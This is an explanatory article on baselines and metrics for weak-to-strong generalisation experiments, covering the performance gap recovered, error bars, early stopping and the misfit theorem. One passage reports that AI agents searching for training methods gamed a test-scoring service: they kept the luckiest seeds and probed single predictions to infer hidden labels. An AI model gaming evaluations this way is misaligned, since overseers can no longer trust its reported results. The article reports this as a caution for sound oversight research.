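# Baselines for Evaluating Weak-to-Strong Generalisation Methods

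## The weak-to-strong experiment and what a baseline is for

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable machine-learning model trains on the flawed answers of a less capable one and ends up more accurate than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the term and the standard experiment for measuring the effect, in which small language models supervise much larger ones. Other groups have since proposed training methods meant to strengthen the effect, and papers introducing these methods typically claim that they outperform an alternative. How informative that claim is depends on the alternative chosen. A baseline is a simpler procedure, run on the same task, that lets readers judge what a new method adds.

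### Why a weak model stands in for people

Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no reviewer could reliably judge whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run.

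That situation is hard to study directly, partly because people who cannot check a model's answers have no ground truth (correct labels) for testing whether a training method worked. The experiment therefore replaces the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one, and both work on tasks to which people already know the answers.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the paper, describes two possible outcomes. The larger model might copy all of its supervisor's errors, since the training rewards copying, or it might learn the intent behind the labels and use its greater ability on the cases the supervisor got wrong. There is reason to hope for the second outcome because the larger model has probably already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The labels then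 only have to draw that knowledge out.

The stand-in is imperfect, and Burns and colleagues describe two ways it may inflate the results. First, future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. To see how much this matters, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave away the weak model's answer. With ordinary training, the larger model then recovered on average 0.002 of the gap between its supervisor's score and the score it could potentially reach, against about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks. High scores in the experiment may therefore not carry over to a model that can easily imitate its supervisor. Second, there may be leakage from pretraining text, which contains plenty of human discussion of the test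 tasks. Knowledge that people have written down may be easier to elicit than knowledge that nobody has written down.

### The procedure and its data splits

For any task with a dataset and a way of scoring answers, the experiment runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, that is, continue its training on the specific task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on examples it has not seen and keep its predictions. These are the weak labels. They can be soft (a probability, such as 0.8 for "yes") or hard (a bare decision).
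3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do with perfect supervision.
5. Score all three models against ground truth on a test set that none of them trained on.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with public models. Its interpretability team lists four separate portions of data, each with its own rule about labels.

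| Split | Purpose | Permitted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training set | Training the weak supervisor | Ground truth |
| Student training set | Training the strong student | Weak labels |
| Validation set | Deciding when to stop the student's training | Weak labels |
| Test set | Scoring all the models | Ground truth, for scoring only |

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as questions about the same passage, in the same half so that the supervisor never labelled items closely related to its training data.

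Accounts differ on which examples the ceiling model should learn from. *What is weak-to-strong generalisation?*, an introductory article from the AI safety education organisation BlueDot, describes a ceiling model trained on the correct answers to the same questions that the supervisor labelled, so the student and ceiling differ only in the quality of their labels. The main script in OpenAI's released code instead trains just one ground-truth model of each size and uses it as both a supervisor and a ceiling. Because a supervisor cannot have trained on the examples it labels, this ceiling must have learned from the supervisor's half of the data. The difference is probably slight when the halves are large and random, but it could shift the ceiling noticeably when they are small, so it helps readers if a paper states which version it used.

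Researchers can easily break the restriction on the validation set because they have the correct labels. Early stopping means keeping the version of the student from the training step that scores best on held-out data. It is legitimate if the scores are based on weak labels. Burns and colleagues also tried it with ground truth and recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks. They ruled this out as a valid method because a supervisor who was really weaker than the student would not have those labels.

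Repeated scoring can also compromise the test set. Burns and colleagues checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language datasets out of that process. The problem was more extreme in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. They withheld the training and test labels but let the agents submit predictions to a remote scoring service as often as they liked. Some agents ran many seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) and kept the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from how the score changed. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set, and they recommend checking any method found this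 way on entirely new datasets.

### Three families of task

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used three kinds of task, each with a different kind of label.

The largest group is 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned all of them into yes/no problems. A multiple-choice science question, for instance, becomes several items, each pairing the question with one correct or incorrect answer. They balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%, and used soft weak labels.

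In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game up to some position and must produce the best next move. The supervisor trains on 50,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and labels another 50,000 for the student. Every model is tested on the same 5,000 puzzles. Here the weak label is the single move to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability, so the student gets no information about the supervisor's confidence.

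The remaining task is reward modelling for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and RLHF uses those predictions to train the assistant. Of the three task families, this is the closest to the practice that motivated the research, though "ground truth" here means recorded human preferences. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. None of the methods Burns and colleagues tried worked consistently across all three families, so beating a baseline on language classification is weak evidence that a method will beat it elsewhere.

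### Performance gap recovered

Three scores come out of each experiment, and Burns and colleagues condense them into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1.

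Burns and colleagues designed their image-recognition experiment partly to address the worry about leakage, so the student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, scored 56.6%. The student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 4.1 / 7.1, or about 0.58. With a larger DINO model, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. The more accurate student had the lower PGR, which is one of several reasons to report the three underlying scores alongside the ratio.

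PGR can also fall below zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers cases in which the student trains on a different kind of data from its supervisor. In its tests on ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately corrupted photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. PGR is not meaningful when the supervisor outscores the ceiling model, and OpenAI's plotting code leaves such pairs out.

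### Floor, ceiling, baseline and ablation

Papers in this field compare a new method's score with several other scores, but use loose terms for them. EleutherAI's write-up, for example, describes the ceiling model as providing "a baseline". It helps to distinguish four terms.

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on ground-truth labels. A strong model trained with weak supervision will usually score between the two. Neither is an alternative to the new method, because the floor measures the supervisor and the ceiling depends on labels that a valid method may not use. A baseline is a simpler way of training or using the strong model under the same rules as the new method. The most basic baseline is naive fine-tuning, which trains the strong model on the weak labels using only the ordinary cross-entropy loss. An ablation is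 the new method with one of its parts removed.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows this division. It lists naive fine-tuning and several variants with altered loss functions as baselines, and reports the supervisor's score and the ceiling separately.

Baselines and ablations are the hardest pair to keep apart, because sometimes a single run is both. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss adds to the ordinary loss a term that rewards the student for favouring its own predictions when they differ from the weak labels. Setting that term's weight to zero leaves naive fine-tuning, so this run is both an ablation of the method and its baseline. The method also uses a moving threshold that makes exactly half of the student's predictions in each batch count as "yes". Removing only the threshold is an ablation but not a baseline. The researchers found that the threshold had little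 or no effect in most cases and helped significantly in a few.

The distinction matters more as methods become more complex. One procedure that Wen and colleagues' agents devised searches the student's internal activations for a direction that tracks truth, resamples the training data according to how well that direction agrees with the weak labels, refines the student with a gradient-free search, and averages 16 separately seeded students. Ablations could show that each step raises the method's score, but not that the whole method is needed, because a much simpler procedure that shares none of the steps might score just as well.

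### What beating the floor proves

A student that scores above its supervisor has generalised beyond its labels, but plain training usually achieves this too, so beating the supervisor does not show that a new method helped. Burns and colleagues found that naively fine-tuned students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting they studied. EleutherAI used an 8-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor, and the student won on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI's standard recipe included a confidence term in the loss, but none of the loss functions it tried was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

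*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that in regression, the task of predicting a quantity, the student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the "misfit", the error that the student still makes on the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's true error is at most 0.20. The student improves on the supervisor by not fully copying it, and the argument does not require a special training method. Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, so the theorem does not cover them directly, and the corrupted-image results show that the gain can fail to appear.

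How easily a student beats the floor also depends on the kind of errors in its labels. Burns and colleagues showed this on a science-question dataset, using two sets of weak labels with equal accuracy. In one set, the errors came from a supervisor whose predictions the student could reproduce exactly, and the student improved on the supervisor very little. In the other, the researchers had flipped correct labels at random. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so the student averaged them out and scored far above its labels. A method tested only on randomly flipped labels would therefore beat the floor comfortably even if it contributed nothing.

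To isolate a method's contribution, the comparison has to hold the models, weak labels and test set fixed and change only the procedure. In the earlier example, the floor is 60, the ceiling is 80 and the naively fine-tuned student scores 70. If a new method scores 74, it gains 14 points over the floor, for a PGR of 0.7, but naive fine-tuning already accounts for 10 of those points. The method itself adds only 4 points, or 0.2 of PGR. Even that gain is provisional, because the strong model might score 75 when simply asked the questions, with no training and no weak labels. In that case, the method would offer no improvement over a simpler alternative. Wen and colleagues therefore included a zero-shot prompting baseline with a carefully optimised prompt, alongside naive fine-tuning and three other existing methods.

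## What the gap-recovered score shows and hides

PGR divides one difference between scores by another, and both contain measurement error. Researchers also choose which models supply the floor and the ceiling. A PGR of 0.7 can therefore reflect a reliable result or chance on a few test questions, and two papers that both report 0.7 may have measured different things.

### How errors in three scores combine

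Write s, w and c for the measured scores of the student, the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, so that PGR = (s − w) / (c − w). Each score comes from a finite test set and a small number of training runs, so a repeat of the experiment would give slightly different values. A small error in each score shifts PGR by the following multiples of that error:

- for s, 1 / (c − w)
- for w, −(1 − PGR) / (c − w)
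- for c, −PGR / (c − w)

If the three errors are independent, squaring these multipliers and weighting them by the variances gives an approximate variance for the ratio:

variance of PGR ≈ [var(s) + (1 − PGR)² var(w) + PGR² var(c)] / (c − w)²

Measurement error in the student's score always contributes in full to the error in PGR. Error in the supervisor's score matters most when PGR is near 0, and error in the ceiling model's score matters most when PGR is near 1. The size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling usually matters more than these differences, because halving it doubles the standard error of PGR.

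In the earlier example of a 60% floor, a 70% student and an 80% ceiling, a test set of 1,000 questions would give each score a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and the PGR of 0.5 a standard error of about 0.09. If the scores were 68%, 70% and 72%, PGR would still be 0.5, but its standard error would be about 0.44. The gap would then be only about two standard errors from zero, so chance could occasionally put the supervisor above the ceiling model. The standard error formula is unreliable for a gap this small because it assumes that errors are small compared with the gap.

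A noisy floor can make PGR unreliable even when the gap is wide. One task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* is to identify animals in photographs from unfamiliar camera locations. Over ten runs, the supervisors averaged 43.83% with a standard deviation of 6.63 points, while the ceiling model averaged 94.76% and barely varied. Naive fine-tuning had a mean PGR of 4.21%. For these figures, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for the PGR of a single run and a standard error of about 4 points for the mean of ten. These estimates are probably too high, because the formula assumes that supervisor and student scores are independent, and better supervisors tended to produce better students in this paper. Still, a mean PGR of 4.21% is weak evidence that the student recovered any of the gap.

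### Why a shared test set calls for a paired bootstrap

Scores on a shared test set are not independent either. All three models normally answer the same questions, so an easy selection raises all their scores. The student also tends to miss some of the same questions as the supervisor, because it learned from the supervisor's labels. With correlation included, the variance of PGR is the variance of s − (1 − PGR)w − PGR·c, divided by (c − w)². If the three scores have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation ρ, this is (1 − ρ) times the value for independent errors, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve the variance.

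Readers cannot make this correction from a table that gives only an error bar for each model, because the table leaves out the correlations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly argues that one error bar per model on a leaderboard is not generally enough to compare any two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half has a standard error of 4 points. Pairing two models' results by question and averaging over repeated predictions reduces the standard error of the comparison to 1 or 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends analysing differences question by question instead of comparing two overall averages.

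For PGR, the most convenient way to do this is a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. For every question drawn, keep the results of all the models together.
3. Recalculate the three scores and PGR.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

A comparison of two methods should use the difference between their PGRs within each resample. If the floor reaches the ceiling in more than a few resamples, PGR is not a usable summary, and accuracy differences should replace it.

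Burns and colleagues split some multiple-choice questions into several yes/no items, so items from the same question were not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors for such groups, and the equivalent in a bootstrap is to resample each question with all its items. Resampling questions does not capture the variation between training runs, which researchers can only measure by training again with other seeds.

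### A four-point gap: the RAVEN results

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* introduces RAVEN, a method that trains a student on the combined labels of several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts how much weight each supervisor gets, along with the student's parameters.

One of the paper's text tasks is sentiment classification of Amazon reviews, where the student trains on reviews by reviewers who do not appear in the supervisors' training data. The table gives the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Accuracies are averages of three runs, with standard deviations.

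| Procedure | Supervisors | Accuracy (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (floor) | – | 68.17 ± 0.02 | 0 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 1 | 68.60 ± 0.10 | 10.88 |
| Confidence loss | 1 | 68.19 ± 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 1 | 67.88 ± 0.15 | −7.36 |
| Plain ensemble | 3 | 68.45 ± 0.24 | 6.95 |
| Bayesian ensemble | 3 | 67.03 ± 0.69 | −28.70 |
| Co-supervised learning | 3 | 69.95 ± 0.14 | 44.77 |
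| RAVEN | 3 | 71.14 ± 0.11 | 74.56 |
| Strong ceiling | – | 72.15 ± 0.02 | 100 |

The gap between floor and ceiling is 3.98 points, so 0.1 point of accuracy moves PGR by about 2.5 points. RAVEN's lead over naive fine-tuning is 2.54 points of accuracy, or 64 points of PGR. This lead is large compared with the variation between runs, so noise does not explain it. The 4-point PGR difference between naive fine-tuning and the plain ensemble could be noise, because it comes from an accuracy difference of 0.15 point, about the size of its standard error.

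RAVEN has three supervisors and naive fine-tuning has one, so comparing them does not meet the requirement for equal numbers of supervisors. The plain ensemble, which averages three supervisors' predictions, is a closer comparison to RAVEN. It did no better than naive fine-tuning here, which suggests that the extra supervisors alone do not explain RAVEN's result. The error bars on the ensemble methods call for some caution because successive runs shared two of their three supervisors.

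The negative values come from students that scored below the floor. The adaptive confidence loss, a variant that adjusts the weight given to the student's own predictions, left the student 0.29 points behind its supervisor. The Bayesian ensemble, which accounts for uncertainty when combining labels, left it 1.14 points behind. Dividing these small shortfalls by a small gap produces −7.36% and −28.70%.

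PGR has no lower limit, and very negative values are hard to compare because a smaller shortfall can produce a much worse score when the gap is small. When the supervisors' training data and the student's came from the same reviewers, the Llama gap shrank to 1.59 points. The Bayesian ensemble fell 3.45 points below the floor and had a PGR of −218%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and unfamiliar reviewers, the same method fell 7.27 points below the floor, but its PGR was only −78% because the gap was 9.32 points.

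A large percentage improvement in PGR can correspond to a small gain in accuracy. The paper reports that RAVEN improves PGR by an average of 57% on text classification under distribution shift, and accuracy by 1.4%. Both figures match an average of relative improvements over the best alternative in each of five settings. In accuracy points, the average gain is about 0.85. Dividing one method's PGR by another's cancels the ceiling and leaves the ratio of their gains over the floor, which becomes very large when the competitor barely beats its supervisor. The PGR improvement is 163% in one setting, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, and averages about 31% in the other four.

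### What the floor stands for

In standard PGR, the floor is the score of a different, smaller model. The strong student's lead over that model combines what the student could already do with what it gained from training on weak labels. Using the student's own zero-shot accuracy as the floor removes what it could already do from the score.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses a ratio of this kind, called Supervision Gap Recovered:

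(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three terms are scores on hard test questions for a model fine-tuned on easy questions, one fine-tuned on hard questions, and one with no fine-tuning. The paper usually found values between 70% and 100% on four benchmarks of science, general knowledge, mathematics and multi-step reasoning. These values measure how much of the benefit of training on hard questions remains when only easy ones are available. They do not show that easy data works better than a weak supervisor with a PGR of 50%, because the floor is different and the labels on the easy questions were meant to be correct.

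The choice of floor can change the sign of the PGR. If the strong model in the running example scores 75% zero-shot, the student with a PGR of 0.5 gets (70 − 75) / (80 − 75), or −1, when measured from that floor. The student beats its supervisor but is less accurate than the strong model was before training. Burns and colleagues saw this in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

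Methods with several supervisors raise a further problem because they have no single weak score. RAVEN's developers use the average accuracy of each method's individual supervisors, which can differ between methods. On a satellite-image task, RAVEN with three supervisors reached 29.46% accuracy and a PGR of 10.06%. Co-supervised learning, with seven supervisors that specialised in different periods, had a lower accuracy of 28.70% but a higher PGR of 13.24%. If both had the same ceiling, co-supervised learning scored higher on PGR because its supervisors were worse, with an implied floor of about 24% against the 26.18% in the table. Measured from 26.18%, its PGR would be about 7.5%.

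Neither floor shows whether the strong model would have done better if trained directly on the labels used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the weakly supervised student with a strong model trained on those limited correct labels. When the ratio is below 1, direct training gives the better model and uses less compute. This can happen even when the student recovers most of the gap over its supervisor.

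### What the ceiling stands for

A strong ceiling comes from one training recipe, so a better recipe can raise it. This matters when a proposed improvement would also help a model trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues dealt with this in their reward-modelling experiment by adding generative fine-tuning, which continues a model's ordinary language-model training on unlabelled text from the task. The text consisted of conversations with ChatGPT and the candidate replies, including those that people had ranked worst. Since the model never saw the rankings, the extra training should not have revealed which reply people preferred. The researchers acknowledge some possible leakage, because humans or stronger models may have written the replies.

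The extra step improved the students, but it also improved the ceiling models, which were trained on the real preference labels. Comparing the improved students with the old ceiling would have counted this general improvement as recovery from weak supervision. Suppose the floor is 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling 70%, so PGR is 0.2. If the extra step raises the student to 65% and the ceiling to 75%, PGR rises to 0.5 against the old ceiling but only to 0.33 against the new one.

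Burns and colleagues therefore gave the ceiling model the same generative fine-tuning, and PGR still improved by about 10–20%. They presumably mean percentage points, since naive fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task and a relative improvement of that size would have been tiny. PGR also improved when the supervisors received the generative fine-tuning, so the gain did not depend on withholding it from them.

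An adjusted ceiling isolates the accuracy lost to imperfect labels under a given recipe. It does not show which final model is best, because a method can make the student much more accurate without changing PGR if it also raises the ceiling. Papers that change the recipe therefore need to report accuracies as well as PGR.

Distribution shift creates a second choice, between a ceiling trained on the student's own data and one trained on data from the test domain. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports both for reward models tested in unfamiliar domains. Naively trained students fell 6.37 points short of models trained on correct labels from the test domain. The change of domain accounted for 5.22 of those points, since even models trained on correct labels from the original domain lost that much, and weak supervision accounted for the other 1.15. The paper's method, ANCHOR, cut the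 loss from weak supervision to 0.23 point but could not reduce the loss from the change of domain. It would seem to have removed about a seventh of the shortfall if measured against the test-domain ceiling, but about four-fifths if measured against the original-domain ceiling.

ANCHOR's students also beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points when tested in their original domain. The ceiling model's score is an estimate of what good labels can achieve, so a PGR slightly above 1 may mean only that the estimate was low or noisy.

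### Averaging over tasks and runs

Most papers combine results from several tasks into one number. There are at least three ways to do this: take the median of the PGRs, take their mean, or average the accuracies first and calculate one PGR from the averages. The table shows all three for RAVEN's five text-classification settings with distribution shift, two of which use medical exam questions.

| Summary of the five settings | Naive fine-tuning | Co-supervised learning | RAVEN |
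|---|---|---|---|
| Median PGR (%) | 17.9 | 28.3 | 53.6 |
| Mean PGR (%) | 25.3 | 19.0 | 55.1 |
| PGR from average accuracies (%) | 28.3 | 22.4 | 48.2 |

RAVEN leads on every summary measure, but the order of the other two methods depends on which measure is used. Co-supervised learning did well on the review data but fell below the floor in both medical settings. How far it fell affects its mean but not its median. A ratio of averages weights each setting in proportion to its gap. The smaller medical model had a gap of only 1.9 points, so it gets 6% of the weight instead of the 20% it has in the mean.

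Burns and colleagues report medians over their 22 language tasks, which stops one task with a tiny gap from dominating the result. But the median could stay the same even if scores on the ten worst tasks fell without limit. They also show every task separately, which removes the ambiguity.

Averaging over repeated runs has a similar effect. In the animal-photograph task, the average accuracies give naive fine-tuning a PGR of 5.9%, but the paper's figure is 4.21%. The supervisors' scores varied so much that calculating PGR in each run and then averaging could be expected to produce a difference of that size.

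The earlier finding that students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption also depends on an average. The researchers used two versions of the AlexNet supervisor, the original and one with a retrained final layer. PGR was negative for 6 kinds of corruption with the original and 14 with the retrained version, and averaging the two PGRs for each kind gives 11. Many of the values were close to zero, so counting negative results makes the evidence look more clear-cut than it is.

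### Where PGR remains useful

When methods share the same models, floor, ceiling and test set, PGR ranks them in the same order as accuracy. The difference between two methods' PGRs is their accuracy difference divided by the gap between ceiling and floor, (s₁ − s₂) / (c − w). For comparing these methods, the gain over the best simple baseline in accuracy points is easier to interpret.

PGR is more useful when the models or tasks change. Larger students usually have higher ceilings, so their accuracy can rise even when weak supervision recovers a smaller share of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that, as students became larger, naive fine-tuning recovered a growing share of the gap on language tasks but a shrinking share in chess when the supervisor stayed the same. Accuracy alone would have obscured that contrast. The comparison is sound when each gap is several times its standard error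 and every experiment defines its floor and ceiling the same way.

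## Naive fine-tuning and the choices inside it

Naive fine-tuning has an exact definition, but that definition doesn't specify several training settings. Some of them can shift the result by several points of PGR, so a method's apparent advantage depends partly on how its developers ran the baseline.

### The definition

For a yes/no task, let y be the weak label, meaning the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and let p be the student's own probability. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

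−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Naive fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained student's weights to reduce the average of this loss over the student's training set, without filtering or correcting the labels.

The implementation differs slightly by task. For yes/no questions, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that produces the model's next word with a small two-output layer, initialised with the weights for the words "0" and "1". Their reward models give each reply a single score, and the difference between two scores, converted to a probability, is the model's prediction of which reply a person would prefer. In chess, the student learns to write the supervisor's move.

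### What the name leaves open

The labels can be soft (the supervisor's probabilities) or hard (those probabilities rounded to 0 or 1), and this choice can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.9. Training on the soft label lowers the student's probability, because the loss is lowest at 0.8, while training on the hard label of 1 raises it. Rounding also strengthens the training signal from labels the supervisor was unsure about. If the student's probability is 0.5, a label of 1 produces a gradient ten times as large as a label of 0.55, so a wrong label moves the student further in the wrong direction.

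The learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) together determine how far the student moves towards the weak labels. Halving the learning rate has roughly the same effect as stopping training halfway.

Researchers also choose which weights to update. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. A linear probe freezes the model and trains only a new output layer on its internal representations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes every layer, but only through a small number of added parameters. One public codebase for rerunning the experiment uses LoRA by default, whereas Burns and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their main results. Full fine-tuning gave them better results than linear probes, although the trends across model sizes were similar. They also tried LoRA at several sizes and found no improvement. Stronger weight decay, dropout, and training a linear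 probe before the full model did not help significantly either. They had not fully tuned these variants, and they note that such restraints could matter more for students that can fit the weak labels well.

Finally, researchers can keep the student's final weights or an earlier version. Even within the original study, these settings differed between task families.

| Setting | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modelling |
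|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard (one move) | Soft |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |

In the image experiment, the linear probe on the smaller DINO model was trained for 20 epochs and the one on the larger model for 5, so the difference between their PGRs (0.58 and 0.42) may not come entirely from the models.

Two papers can therefore both report a "naive fine-tuning" baseline but train it differently. One might use soft labels for two epochs with early stopping, and the other hard labels for five epochs without it. So copying a naive score from an earlier paper is risky, even when the dataset and models match. The baseline can also be unfair within one paper. If a new method combines a new loss with early stopping, while the naive student trains to the end, the gain attributed to the new loss includes whatever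 early stopping contributed.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues' 2023 results for naive fine-tuning are still a common reference point, but they are specific to the models and settings tested. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and was often above 50% for the largest students, but the median was only about 25% when the largest student was paired with the smallest supervisor.

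In chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in compute.

These figures are not standard for naive fine-tuning on newer tasks. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic built tests from chat preferences, mathematics and coding that were meant to be difficult and hard to exploit. Most of their manually tuned baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

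### Overfitting before the first epoch ends

A student trained on weak labels can overfit without memorising examples or seeing any of them twice, because the supervisor's errors are partly systematic. If the supervisor tends to label long answers as correct, for instance, every new batch contains more evidence for that false rule. More data then helps the student learn the rule instead of averaging it out. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, naive fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

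In reward modelling, when the supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on ground truth generally rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Students on the language tasks also overfitted to the weak labels.

Agreement between the student and its supervisor provides further evidence. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes/no questions and the student gives the same answer on 70%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 10% of the questions, because they can agree on a correct answer at most 60% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three task families.

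Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Another model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit when fine-tuning data are limited. This would explain how a large student can lose accuracy late in training and still end up more accurate than its supervisor.

### Valid and invalid early stopping

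Early stopping can help if accuracy peaks partway through training, but a valid procedure has to find the peak using only weak labels.

Held-out weak labels can reveal memorisation of particular training examples, but they are a poor guide to systematic imitation, because they contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 validation questions, and compare two versions of the student:

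| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the supervisor is right (of 70) | 65 | 68 |
| Correct where the supervisor is wrong (of 30) | 15 | 7 |
| Accuracy on ground truth | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement with weak labels | 80% | 91% |

Early stopping on weak labels would choose the late version, although the early one is more accurate.

Burns and colleagues found that, on the language tasks, stopping on ground truth raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the final student. It beat stopping on weak labels by 10 points, so the valid method, stopping on weak labels, appears to gain about 5 points over the final student. In reward modelling, stopping on ground truth gained about 5 points over the final student. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of ground truth, because the researchers picked the best of many noisy test scores.

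Using weak labels instead of ground truth to decide when to stop training reduced performance more when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. For large gaps on the language tasks, ground-truth stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 15 points with naive fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss, which itself reduces overfitting to the weak labels.

With a 20-point gap between floor and ceiling, 5 points of PGR equal 1 point of accuracy, but published improvements can be about that size. A fair naive baseline should therefore include early stopping on weak labels whenever the new method uses it, and probably in other cases too, since it needs no extra information. Early stopping on ground-truth labels can still be a useful diagnostic because it gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy the student reached and then lost, but its score should not appear in the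 same column as the scores of valid methods.

### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Under the misfit theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student's error is below the supervisor's by at least the misfit, its remaining error on the weak labels. The theorem concerns a student that trains to completion. All three quantities are average squared differences, and the result depends on four conditions:

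- The task is regression with squared loss.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also available.
- The true function is in that set (the "realisability" assumption).
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels over the whole data distribution, not just over a finite sample.

For example, suppose two inputs are equally common, the correct value for both is 5, and the supervisor predicts 4 for one and 8 for the other. The student can only give the same number for every input, so its best fit to the weak labels is their average, 6. The supervisor's error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, the misfit is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, and the student's error is 1, which is the difference between them. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it cannot represent the supervisor's pattern of errors.

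The proof generalises this picture. The student's function is the projection of the supervisor's function onto the convex set, meaning the nearest point in it. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem for such projections, the squared distance from the supervisor's function to any point in the set is at least the sum of the squared distances from the projection to the supervisor's function and to that point. Taking the true function as the point gives the theorem being proved.

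Realisability is essential. If the correct values in the example were 3 and 9, the supervisor's error would be only 1, while the student would still predict 6 and have an error of 9. The misfit would still be 4, but it would now arise because the student was too limited to fit a good supervisor's predictions.

A second theorem in the paper relaxes two of the conditions. The true function can lie at a small squared distance ε from the student's set, and the student can train on a finite sample of n examples, provided that the functions' values are bounded. This adds an error term proportional to √ε and others that shrink with the fourth root of n. Halving the latter would take 16 times as much data, so the guarantee can be weak for small datasets.

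Convexity holds for a linear probe, but does not generally hold when fine-tuning changes all the weights of a neural network. The theorem is therefore closest to the version of naive fine-tuning that trains only a linear probe. In experiments with that version on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to classification. It measures misfit with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far apart two probability distributions are, and the guaranteed improvement is in cross-entropy loss. A lower loss does not guarantee more correct yes/no decisions, so the result does not translate directly into accuracy or PGR.

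### When stopping early is the source of the gain

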